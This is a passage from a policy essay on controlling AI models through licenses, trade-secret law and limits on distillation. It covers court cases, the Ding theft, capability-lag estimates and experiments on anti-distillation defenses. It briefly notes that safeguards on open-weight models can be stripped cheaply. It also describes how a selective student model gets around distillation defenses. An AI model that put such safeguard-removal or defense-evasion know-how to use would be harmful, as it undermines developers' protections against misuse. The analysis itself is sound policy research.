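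Even a valid contract may be unenforceable, because federal copyright law overrides (preempts) state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright, and contract law is state law. Courts disagree about when this applies. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the federal appeals court in Chicago held that a simple two-party contract is not equivalent to copyright. The appeals court in New York took a different view in 2022, in a case where the lyrics site Genius had accused Google of breaching its terms of service by copying its transcriptions. The court held that Genius couldn't use a contract to control the copying of lyrics it didn't own. Two years later a federal judge in California rejected a similar claim by the social media company X against a firm that collected public posts by X's users, writing that X was trying to set up "its own private copyright system".

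Henderson and Lemley expect bans on building competing models to fare worst under these rulings, because they restrict both copying and competition. Bans on harmful uses have a better chance. A rule against impersonating people, for example, protects privacy and reputation, which copyright does not cover.

A developer that won its case might still get little, because it would struggle to put a price on the harm it suffered when someone used its model to write scam emails. Federal anti-hacking law is also unlikely to help, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that misusing a system one may lawfully access isn't hacking. Meta sent copyright takedown notices for unofficial copies of the first Llama model in 2023, but it gave up as the copies spread and people contested the notices. Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce a ban on harmful use. They suggest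 one reason is that AI companies collect training data from websites whose own terms may forbid it, so a ruling that such terms are binding could hurt them.

### Replies to the argument

American courts have not settled whether copyright protects model weights, and a developer could still argue that it does, as it protects compiled software. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler translates code a programmer wrote, whereas nobody writes the weights in any form. This seems right under the Copyright Office's current view of authorship, but it may not hold in countries with different rules.

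The better reply relies on contract law. In *ProCD*, the court enforced a ban on commercial use of a database of telephone listings, even though copyright doesn't protect such facts. Several other appeals courts take the same approach. Henderson and Lemley accept that in those places a company that clicked to accept a license might well have to honor its terms, especially specific ones that have little to do with copying.

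Licenses can also influence people even if no one sues. A company may follow terms it could probably defeat in court, because winning would be slow and expensive. Henderson and Lemley cite research by the law professor Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, who found that people feel obliged to keep contracts that the law wouldn't enforce.

Legislators can also back a license with a statute. California's AI Transparency Act requires covered developers to make their licensees agree to preserve a model's ability to mark its output as AI-generated. If a developer learns that a licensee has removed this ability, it must revoke the license within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the model. Henderson and Lemley doubt that the contract term will be enforceable, but the duty to stop comes from the Act itself, so it applies whether or not copyright protects the weights.

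These replies make a license useful against a company that accepted it and that a court can find, but not against a stranger with an unofficial copy.

### Open-source software

Courts have enforced open-source software licenses, which rely on the copyright that programmers own in their code. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), the Federal Circuit held that the license terms were conditions a copyright owner could enforce. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar ruling in which a Milan court held that a company that had broken the terms of a permissive license lost the license retroactively, so its commercial distribution of the software became infringement. The owners of model weights may not have this remedy.

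In a 2005 study of almost 40,000 open-source projects on the SourceForge website, the economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole found that projects with less restrictive licenses attracted more contributors. Projects for other developers were also less likely to have restrictive licenses than projects for ordinary users. The licenses may not have caused the difference in contributors, since programmers choose licenses to suit their projects. The licenses the study called restrictive required programmers to share their changes, and none worked like a modern ban on surveillance. Still, the findings suggest that a model developer that adds restrictions risks losing other developers to a rival that doesn't.

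Users can also leave when an owner tightens its terms. After the company behind Terraform, a tool for managing cloud servers, changed its license, more than 140 companies switched within six weeks to a free alternative based on the earlier code, according to Jewitt and colleagues. Users of an open-weight model can likewise keep using the older version, although they can't cheaply train a successor.

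IBM took the opposite approach in 2005, reducing legal risk by promising not to assert 500 patents against open-source software. It also helped set up a commons for such pledges. Wen Wen, Marco Ceccagnoli and Chris Forman found that start-ups then released more open-source products in software markets where more of the pledged patents applied. The effect was larger where a few companies owned most of the patents and where products built heavily on earlier ones. IBM chose which patents to pledge, so markets that were already growing may explain part of the result.

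This is a better outcome than the Eco-Patent Commons achieved, probably because software start-ups already had the code and the skills and mainly lacked protection from lawsuits. Many AI developers are in the same position with a published safety method, so clear permission could be more useful to them than it was to a factory that also needed new equipment.

### How often restrictions disappear

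License restrictions can disappear when someone adapts a model and uploads the new version. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, compared the license labels of 320,065 pairs of models on Hugging Face, each a parent and a version that someone had trained further. The labels differed in 15% of pairs, and the changes were mostly from company and OpenRAIL terms to permissive or copyleft ones. Versions of models under Google's Gemma license, for example, were most often labeled Apache 2.0 or MIT, though the Gemma license required anyone passing on a modified model to include "a copy of this Agreement".

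The 15% is an average over all licenses, including permissive ones that people have little reason to change, so the rate for restrictive licenses could be quite different. Some changes may also be lawful. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers feel pressure to be open more than they fear enforcement.

Far more restrictions disappear when programmers build models into software. Jewitt and colleagues (2025) searched GitHub, a site for sharing code, for Python programs that use any of 9,112 popular models. They kept only programs that ran the model, not those that just mentioned it in a comment, which left 136,375 projects. Projects had the same category of license as the model only 0.4% of the time when the model's license was AI-specific, compared with 92% when it was permissive. By the study's rules, 35.5% of the 362,424 links between a model and a project broke the model's license,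 and 85% of those violations involved replacing an AI-specific license with a permissive one.

Their 2026 study found that AI-specific licenses had a survival rate of 4.2%. It used a different sample, limited to models that list their training data, as only about 7% of models on Hugging Face do. For example, of the 321 applications that used StarCoder, a model for writing code, and had a known license, 314 had dropped StarCoder's use restrictions from their labels. Copyleft licenses survived this step 39% of the time. Programmers have had tools for tracking copyleft in software for decades, but no comparable tools for use restrictions.

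Both studies tracked labels, and a missing label has less legal effect than these rates suggest. A typical program names a model and downloads the weights separately from Hugging Face. An MIT license on the program covers its code and doesn't change the license on the weights. Jewitt and colleagues count using the MIT license alone as a violation because many AI licenses require their terms to accompany any product that uses the model. When they applied a European Commission compatibility table that has no rules for AI licenses, the violation rate fell from 35.5% to 3.2%.

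When a program includes a model but omits its license terms, a hospital or police department that installs the program may never learn that the license forbids medical advice or surveillance. Better tools could fix this by passing the terms along automatically, which would help users who want to comply.

### Llama in Chinese military research

The best-known violation of a model license came to light in November 2024, when Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Llama into a tool called ChatBIT for gathering and processing military intelligence. Meta replied that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorized and violated its policy, which banned military uses. It also called the role of one outdated American model irrelevant, given how much China was investing in AI. A few days later, Meta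 announced that it would let American defense agencies and their contractors use Llama.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the case as a sign that licenses have limited force against misuse. Meta had no practical way to stop the researchers, who already had the weights and worked for a government that was unlikely to help. The violation became public, and Meta could object to it, only because the researchers published a paper about their work.

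Meta's reply also has some merit. The researchers used a small, old model and could have used a Chinese one, so the case is weak evidence of how much military value the license failed to protect. The exception for American agencies separately showed that an owner can waive a private ban whenever it likes, a weakness Llama's terms share with the Broad Institute's gene-editing licenses.

### Commercial terms on Chinese models

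Chinese developers released many of their earlier models under MIT or Apache 2.0. Some have since added terms to their licenses, mostly about money. The programmer Willison (2026) traced this change in Moonshot AI's Kimi models. In July 2025, Moonshot released Kimi K2 under the MIT License with the added condition that any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue prominently display the name "Kimi K2".

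Moonshot AI's license for Kimi K3, released a year later, keeps a similar rule and adds a stricter one. A company that sells access to the model needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in any 12 months. Companies that use K3 only internally are exempt. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* notes that almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds this threshold and predicts that Moonshot will ask for a share of the revenue. The K3 license's only rule on misuse is that users obey the law.

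Moonshot may not be alone, as *Is the Era of Commercial‑Ready Chinese Open‑Source LLMs Ending?*, by Old Zhang's AI Learning, reports that another Chinese developer, MiniMax, banned commercial use of its M2.7 model without written permission. The House Homeland Security Committee, which investigated Chinese models together with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, concluded in 2026 that "the monetization phase has begun" and warned that models that are cheap to adopt could become expensive once users depend on them.

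The commercial terms will probably work better than bans on harmful use, even though both have the same copyright problem. Hosting companies advertise their models, so Moonshot can see who is selling K3. These companies have money to lose, and they want early access to the next model. Moonshot also has a financial reason to pursue companies that break the terms, which Meta didn't have when someone misused Llama.

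### Whom a license can stop

A license can't stop a determined criminal who already has the weights. The developer may not know that the person has the model, and a fraudster who ignores criminal law is unlikely to obey Meta's acceptable use policy. Technical safeguards don't solve the problem, because users can remove them. The House committee estimated that removing the safeguards from a leading Chinese open-weight model would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. People can also rename a model and build it into other products, which makes its origin hard to trace.

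Public authorities have more power than licensors to act against misuse of downloadable models. Stable Diffusion's license terms would forbid making sexual images of real people without their consent, yet Henderson and Lemley found no lawsuit by a model developer against people who used such models to make them. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that used models this way, under California's business laws. The city didn't need a contract with the operators or a copyright in the model, but it did have to find them, and that requirement also limits what a public ban can achieve.

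Legitimate researchers are more likely than criminals to obey a license. Testing whether someone can remove a model's safeguards is a normal part of safety research, but the Llama 3.2 policy forbids removing them and makes no exception for good-faith research. Henderson and Lemley report that AI companies have cited their terms of service when threatening researchers whose results they disliked. A cautious university lawyer might therefore advise against such a study. Developers could reduce this harm by adding an exception for safety testing to their licenses.

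A license could probably do most for safety by setting rules for hosting companies. Few people own the hardware to run the largest models, and Moonshot's K3 takes up 1.56 terabytes, so most people will use it through a host. Moonshot's license gives it some control over large hosts, and a developer could use the same kind of clause to require them to screen requests and close abusers' accounts. This would affect casual misusers who rely on a host, but a well-funded group could rent machines and run the model itself.

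## Trade secrets: theft, hiring and how long a lead lasts

A developer that never releases its weights can control them without a license, as long as nobody leaks or steals them. Trade secret law helps against leaks and theft but not against independent discovery. Engineers who change jobs may also take their general skill and experience with them, so in practice the law protects files much better than ideas.

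### What a thief could take

In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) sorts an AI company's secrets into weights, algorithmic secrets, training data and chip designs. Helen Toner leads a technology policy center at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board.

Model weights are more valuable to a thief than training data or chip designs. A thief who copies them gets everything the model can do, without the research team, the months of work or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it, and can then modify it. Chip designs are the least valuable because they are of limited use to anyone without access to a leading-edge chip factory, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, operates most of those. Training data falls in between. It includes text scraped from the internet, which a rival could also collect, but also examples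 written by experts and ratings of model answers, which are expensive to recreate.

Algorithmic secrets are the private insights that go into designing and training a model, such as its architecture, the order of the training steps, and practical know-how. Toner notes that these secrets may fit in a few sentences, or even one, and that researchers often carry them in their heads from one employer to the next.

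The difference in size matters a great deal for security. Toner puts the weights of a leading model at several terabytes. If the file were five terabytes and the company let no more than one gigabyte a day leave its servers, copying the file would take more than 13 years. A thief could round the weights to shrink the file to a quarter of its size, but would get a slightly worse model and still need over three years. The limit wouldn't stop someone from taking a 200-character sentence, which fits in a text message or in a person's memory.

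Few employees need to handle the weights directly, so a company can also restrict who has access. It can't do the same with ideas without slowing its own research, because researchers have to discuss them. If an idea does get out, an owner who sues has to identify it, prove that it was secret, and prove that the rival got it from a former employee rather than thinking of it independently. The last is hard to prove, because remembering an idea usually leaves no evidence like the server record of a copied file.

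### Linwei Ding

The best-documented theft of AI secrets concerned chips and data centers. Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022. The files described the chips, networking and software that Google uses to train large models. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports that he founded a company in China, Zhisuan, in 2023 and downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, shortly before leaving Google. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* reports that the government counted 105 of the documents as trade secrets and argued that they let him "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer.

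In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, as the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* announced. Espionage is harder to prove because prosecutors must show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or something it controls. Judge Vince Chhabria found too little evidence of that and threw out all seven espionage counts in August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

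Each remaining count carried up to ten years in prison. Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year minus one day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Another engineer, who pleaded guilty to one count of stealing trade secrets about missile detection, got a much longer sentence of 46 months, the Justice Department reported.

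The Ding case is good evidence that an insider could copy sensitive files for a year without being stopped. But according to The Wire China, prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding passed the secrets to anyone, so the case does little to show that theft spreads AI techniques.

In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the investment firm MiraclePlus and three related partnerships. It used a 2023 law that requires sanctions on foreigners who take part in or benefit from major thefts of American trade secrets, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Americans may not invest in these organizations or buy significant amounts of their debt. Such sanctions can reach companies that American courts can't, but they hurt only companies that want American money.

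Congress may also make espionage easier to prove. In July 2026 two senators, John Cornyn and Tom Cotton, and the chairman of the House China committee, John Moolenaar, introduced the Stop PRC Economic Espionage Act. It would treat every organization based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea as an instrument of its government, according to IANS's *US bill targets Chinese firms in espionage cases* (2026). Prosecutors could then prove espionage by showing that a thief intended to benefit a company in one of those countries. Ding had founded such a company, so the espionage counts would probably have survived under this law. The maximum sentence for each count would have been 15 years instead of 10, but this would have made little difference because the judge imposed less than one year.

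### Two break-ins

In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that the intruder had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds its models, and that executives had told employees, but not the FBI, about the break-in. This is the kind of theft one would expect given Toner's category of algorithmic secrets. The intruder didn't need the model weights to learn OpenAI's ideas, because employees had written those ideas down for one another. Trade secret law was little help, since a company needs a defendant to sue.

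The second break-in was in the spring of 2026 at Mercor, which supplies training data to several leading American AI companies. The hackers took four terabytes, and Toner thinks much of it could be used to train advanced models. A small frontier model's weights are about that size, so size alone doesn't protect a file if nobody limits how much data can leave. A laboratory can also lose secrets through a supplier, however well it guards them itself. Its contract with the supplier may entitle it to damages, but damages can't make the data secret again.

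### Suits over departing staff

Companies sue each other over trade secrets more often than governments prosecute. In one of the best-known cases, Google's sister company Waymo, which develops self-driving cars, sued Uber in 2017, alleging that the engineer Anthony Levandowski had downloaded about 14,000 files before leaving to start a company that Uber then bought. Uber settled during the trial in 2018, giving Waymo Uber shares worth about $245 million and promising not to use Waymo's confidential information. Levandowski later pleaded guilty to one count of trade secret theft. A judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, but President Trump pardoned him before he served any of it.

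xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has had less success against OpenAI. In August 2025 it sued one of its former engineers, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied secrets about its model Grok before taking a job at OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin quickly issued a temporary order that kept him from working on generative AI there. A month later xAI sued OpenAI itself, alleging a campaign to poach its staff for their secrets. In February 2026 Lin dismissed that complaint, though she allowed xAI to revise it. xAI had described what several departing employees did, but it hadn't plausibly alleged that OpenAI told them to take anything or used what they took.

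Hiring a rival's researchers is legal, even when the new employer wants them for what they know. To win a trade secret case, the former employer has to show that the new one acquired or used a particular secret. When Waymo sued Uber, it could start from a record of thousands of downloads. A company whose researcher left with only an idea will rarely have that much evidence.

### How hiring law affects the spread of ideas

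Employers try to control where their employees work next because it is hard to prove that someone used a remembered idea. A noncompete agreement bars an employee from joining a competitor for a set time after leaving. California, home to most of the leading American AI laboratories, has refused to enforce most noncompetes since 1872. In 1999 the law professor Ronald Gilson argued that this rule explained why Silicon Valley had overtaken the technology cluster around Boston, since engineers in California could take what they had learned to the next company.

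Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer tested this in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006), using a monthly government survey to track how often college-educated men in the computer industry changed employers. The rate in Silicon Valley was about 40% above the sample average. Other computer clusters in California had similarly high rates, which fits Gilson's explanation because the same law applies there. But outside the computer industry, Californians didn't change jobs unusually often, so the law can't be the whole explanation.

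A change in Michigan's law gives cleaner evidence. Michigan banned noncompetes for decades until 1985, when legislators rewriting the state's antitrust law repealed the ban, apparently by accident. In a 2009 study, Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming used patent records to compare Michigan inventors with inventors in other states that didn't enforce noncompetes, before and after the change. They found that job changes in Michigan fell by about 8% relative to the other states. The drop was about twice as large for inventors who specialized in a narrow field, as many AI researchers do.

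An 8% drop would hardly protect an idea that many people know. Suppose 50 employees know a one-sentence secret and each has a 2% chance of moving to a rival in any month. Cutting that rate by 8% lowers the chance that at least one of them moves within a month from 64% to 60%, and raises the average wait for the first departure only from 1.6 months to 1.7. Even if the law halved the rate, the average wait would be about two and a half months. If only three people knew the secret, it would take well over a year on average for one of them to leave, even at 2% a month.

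The Michigan figure averages in inventors who never signed a noncompete, so the effect could be larger at a company that required one of every researcher. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had used noncompetes of up to a year for some staff in Britain, where courts enforce reasonable ones, and had kept paying them until the noncompetes ended.

Some American states go further and let an employer block a move even if the employee never signed a noncompete. Under the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, a judge can bar people from a job at a rival if they couldn't do it without using their old employer's secrets. In a 2018 study, Andrea Contigiani, David Hsu and Iwan Barankay compared inventors in states that adopted the doctrine with inventors elsewhere, and found that it hurt innovation, as measured by patents. Their results fit with a loss of motivation, because inventors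 who can't easily change jobs gain less from building a reputation outside their company. Some of the decline also came from companies keeping secret what they would otherwise have patented. The study didn't find support for the explanation that fewer moves meant fewer combinations of ideas.

Secrecy law can also encourage research. The economist Ivan Png studied the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that American states adopted at different times from around 1980. In a 2017 paper, he found that stronger protection was associated with more research spending by large companies and by high-technology companies. His separate work linked it to fewer patents in industries where secrecy works well. For a dangerous capability, these effects oppose each other, because the developer does more research but publishes less of it. States chose when to adopt the law, so other changes in their economies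 may partly explain the results.

None of these studies measured how fast a particular technique reached competitors. They do suggest that stricter hiring rules would slow the spread of both dangerous and protective techniques, since the same people know both. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021 to start a company centered on safety research. An enforceable noncompete might have prevented the company's founding, and with it the safety methods Anthropic has since published, but there would also have been one fewer company racing to build more capable models.

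### How long a lead lasts

In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published a study of how quickly secrets leaked from 100 American companies. Competitors usually knew the details of a new product or process within about a year. Nobody has repeated the study for AI, so the closest substitute is the capability lag, which is how long one group of models takes to match another's performance.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes the best open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests and counts back to the day when a publicly available closed model first reached it. The research group Epoch AI averages the gap over time on its own index. Two papers estimate the gap in cybersecurity. One is Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also for Epoch AI. The other is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from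 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models on its own hacking tasks. *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 benchmarks and separates the public ones from those whose questions are private.

| Estimate | Ability measured | Lag of open-weight models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average since January |
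| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 93 days |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, private tests | 8–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

The measured lag depends as much on the choice of test as on the date. Open-weight models look much further behind on private tests than on public ones, probably because developers can train toward questions they have seen. On AISI's 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, matched closed models four months older. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it only matched a model nearly seven months older. AISI trusts the second result less because it has few such simulations. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag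 of 6 to 10 months.

The lag also depends on when it is measured. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, the model was 64 days behind. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, only because 29 more days had passed. All these estimates count from a closed model's public release. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case their techniques stayed ahead for longer than the table shows.

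Even so, a few months is a short time for a court case. Ding began copying files in May 2022 and was sentenced in September 2026. Judge Lin took five months to rule on whether xAI's first complaint against OpenAI could go forward. By the time an owner wins such a case, the secret will often be common knowledge. An emergency order like the one against Li is fast enough, but only if the owner discovers the theft quickly. Otherwise the law works mainly by deterrence, and a sentence of under a year may not deter an engineer who hopes to raise millions for a new company.

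### Why the lag can't isolate the law's effect

A lag measures only when the follower caught up, not how, so a three-month lag doesn't prove that trade secret law has failed, and a seven-month lag in cybersecurity doesn't prove that it works.

According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a follower can catch up by doing its own research, hiring from the leader, picking up gossip, reconstructing a method from public information, or training on the leader's outputs (distillation). After DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team used limited public information to come close to reproducing it within seven months. Several laboratories followed OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months, sometimes with several times less computing power.

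How far a follower lags depends on its fastest way of learning a technique. Suppose it needs two months to train a model once it knows the technique, which it could learn by hiring after three months, by working it out after four, or by theft after six. The lag is five months. A perfect law against theft would not change that, because hiring is faster. A ban on hiring would raise the lag to six months, because the follower would then work the technique out. Now suppose the technique is harder and would take 12 months to work out. The lag is still five months today, but a ban on hiring would raise it to eight, and a ban on both hiring and theft would raise it to 14. The current lag therefore doesn't show whether the law matters a great deal or hardly at all.

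Computing power also affects the lag. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A follower with so little computing power would probably trail even if it knew every secret. Epoch AI also describes a hypothetical follower that learns a rival's methods on the day of release and then needs about three months for a new training run. Moonshot matched Claude Fable 5.1 in only 64 days, so it probably had most of the necessary techniques beforehand, unless it was only refining a model it had already trained.

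No open-weight developer seems to have stolen and released the weights of a current frontier model, since that release would have had no lag. The lag figures wouldn't show a theft by a government that kept the weights for its own use.

To isolate the law's effect, researchers would need a change that affects one route but not the others, as Michigan's law did. Most of the leading American AI laboratories are in California and under the same hiring rules, so there is little difference in law to study. Comparing DeepMind's staff in Britain with its staff in California might work better, if researchers could trace when techniques known to each group appeared at other companies. They couldn't rely on citations, as the mouse and gene studies did, because a company using someone else's secret doesn't cite it. The indexes can't be used to measure a lag in safety methods either, because they compare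 what models can do, not how well their developers have protected them against misuse.

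## Distillation: what it transfers and what the law can do about it

A company can learn from a rival's model by sending it questions and training its own model on the answers, without hiring anyone or copying a file. Many American officials call this theft when Chinese developers do it, but it doesn't fit well into any branch of intellectual property law. The clearest violations involve how some distillers get access to the model. Nobody has measured how much frontier developers gain from distillation, and people who have studied it disagree about whether it is a useful shortcut or the main reason Chinese models have caught up.

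### How one model learns from another

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean popularized distillation in 2015. In their version, a small "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model gives to each possible answer. If the teacher rates a picture as 70% likely to be a dog, 25% a wolf and 5% a truck, the student learns that dogs resemble wolves, which the label "dog" alone wouldn't teach it.

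Developers can do this with their own models, but a rival's hosted model normally returns only text, so outsiders have to train on that text. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the researcher Nathan Lambert describes this as a kind of synthetic data, which he calls arguably the most useful method AI researchers have for improving models day to day.

According to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, developers use a stronger model in four ways:

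- They ask it to write new training material, such as programming tasks with solutions.
- They collect its reasoning traces, the step-by-step working it produces before an answer, so that the student can imitate the method as well as the result. Many American companies now hide these traces or display only a summary.
- They have it clean their data by finding duplicates, junk and subtle errors.
- They have it grade the student's own attempts at a problem, and train the student to repeat the successful ones. A simple program can check a sum, but only a capable model can judge whether someone has correctly translated a whole program into another language.

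Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a typical project in November 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The example comes from a Reuters investigation, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (AsiaOne, 2026), in which a former Alibaba engineer said the attraction is that the result of one expensive query can be reused.

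Distillation helps least with reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts problems and learns from its own successes. Lambert points out that most of the computing power at this stage goes to generating these attempts, which another model can't supply. A few copied solutions can still help a student model that would otherwise fail every problem and have no successes to learn from. But DeepSeek reported in its 2025 paper on R1 that it had trained one version by reinforcement learning alone, without such examples.

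Lambert reports many cases in which a teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse, so developers have to experiment to find out which data help.

### Experiments with small models

In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a teacher model can stay useful to its users while becoming harder to copy. The teacher was a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had made by distillation. They trained the student, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, on the teacher's written solutions to math problems, then tested it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems.

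They compared two defenses. Antidistillation sampling changes the teacher's word choices so that training on them improves a stand-in for the student as little as possible. Product of Experts, their own method, blends the teacher's word probabilities with those of a weaker stand-in model. On GSM8K, each word's probability was proportional to the teacher's probability raised to the power 0.35, multiplied by the weaker model's raised to the power 0.65. If the teacher gives one word an 80% chance and another 20%, and the weaker model gives the reverse, the blend picks the first word only about 40% of the time.

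Earlier tests of such defenses had assumed a student that learns equally from every answer. Allouah and colleagues added a selective student, which gives each answer a weight proportional to *e^(ηv)*, where *v* estimates how much the answer would improve the student and *η* sets how selective the student is. When *η* is 1, an answer with a value of 2 gets about seven times the weight of an answer with a value of 0. This lets the student mostly ignore answers that the defense has ruined, such as one that repeated the word "raiding" over and over.

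| Test | Defense | Teacher's score | Ordinary student | Selective student | Time to generate answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| GSM8K | Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| GSM8K | Product of Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |
| MATH | None | 62% | 15% | 15% | 1× |
| MATH | Antidistillation sampling | 61% | 9% | 13% | 3.9× |
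| MATH | Product of Experts | 60% | 9% | 13% | 2.3× |

Antidistillation sampling cut the ordinary student's GSM8K score by 23 points but the selective student's by only 5. It also lowered the teacher's score by 5 points and nearly tripled its response time. A provider that used it on everyone would therefore reduce accuracy for its customers about as much as for a selective distiller. The protection in practice is probably weaker still, because this student could only reweight the answers it already had, while a company could also choose better questions. In a separate test, students learned something from the short summaries that commercial models display in place of their reasoning.

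These results show that distillation is hard to block, but they give little evidence of how much it helps a leading developer. The student had about a thousandth as many parameters as Moonshot's Kimi K3. It scored about two-thirds as high as its undefended teacher on the easier test but only a quarter as high on the harder one, so results from a small student may not show how much a large one can learn.

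CNAS reports that Epoch AI made limited measurements of public distilled models and found that distillation meaningfully improved their performance on specific benchmarks. A direct test would require training a large Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. CNAS estimates this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders don't have the original model or the data.

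### What companies and governments have reported

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Lambert estimated the total at 150 billion to 400 billion tokens (word fragments), assuming 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange. Olmo 3, an open model he worked on at the Allen Institute for AI, used about 20 billion tokens for the training stage in which a model imitates good answers.

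DeepSeek's share comes to between 1.5 billion and 3.75 billion tokens under Lambert's own assumption, though he considers it too small to matter. CNAS cites an Epoch AI estimate that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens for the same stage of training R1, so the share could have mattered if DeepSeek chose its questions well. However, many of the questions asked Claude to grade answers and may have produced much shorter replies.

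Anthropic later accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, with 28.8 million interactions through 25,000 fraudulent accounts over six weeks, according to CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (2026). That averages about 27 interactions per account per day, which a busy programmer could match, so a provider has to look for patterns across many accounts. It may not see all of the accounts, because some customers reach its models through cloud companies that promise to keep their prompts private.

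In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA jointly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), calls distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and lists the American models each allegedly used. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled 12 models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and most of the 12 models came out after those first releases.

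| American model on the agencies' list for V3 and R1 | First public release |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | April 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", don't exactly match the name of any OpenAI model. Of the ten that do match a model, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were public before R1. DeepSeek released updated versions of V3 and R1 during 2025, so the agencies may have meant those versions. Even then, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after the period the agencies give. The errors don't disprove the accusation, since the agencies may have combined several campaigns into one, but the list can't explain how DeepSeek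 built the original R1.

The agencies' list for Moonshot has a different problem, because it includes a model whose outputs are lawful to train on. OpenAI released that model, gpt-oss-20b, for anyone to download under the permissive Apache 2.0 license. The list also includes Claude Fable 5, which the agencies say Moonshot used for Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology official, had made the same accusation in July without explaining how the government knew.

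Reuters found more open evidence in a review of over 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents. Distillation had spread from academic experiments to mainstream industrial use, and researchers at Alibaba and elsewhere had published papers describing how they used OpenAI's models. The documents encouraged distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for factories but didn't tell companies to distill American models. Much of the recorded activity involved training small, specialized models, so the review is weak evidence about how China's strongest models caught up.

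### How much distillation explains

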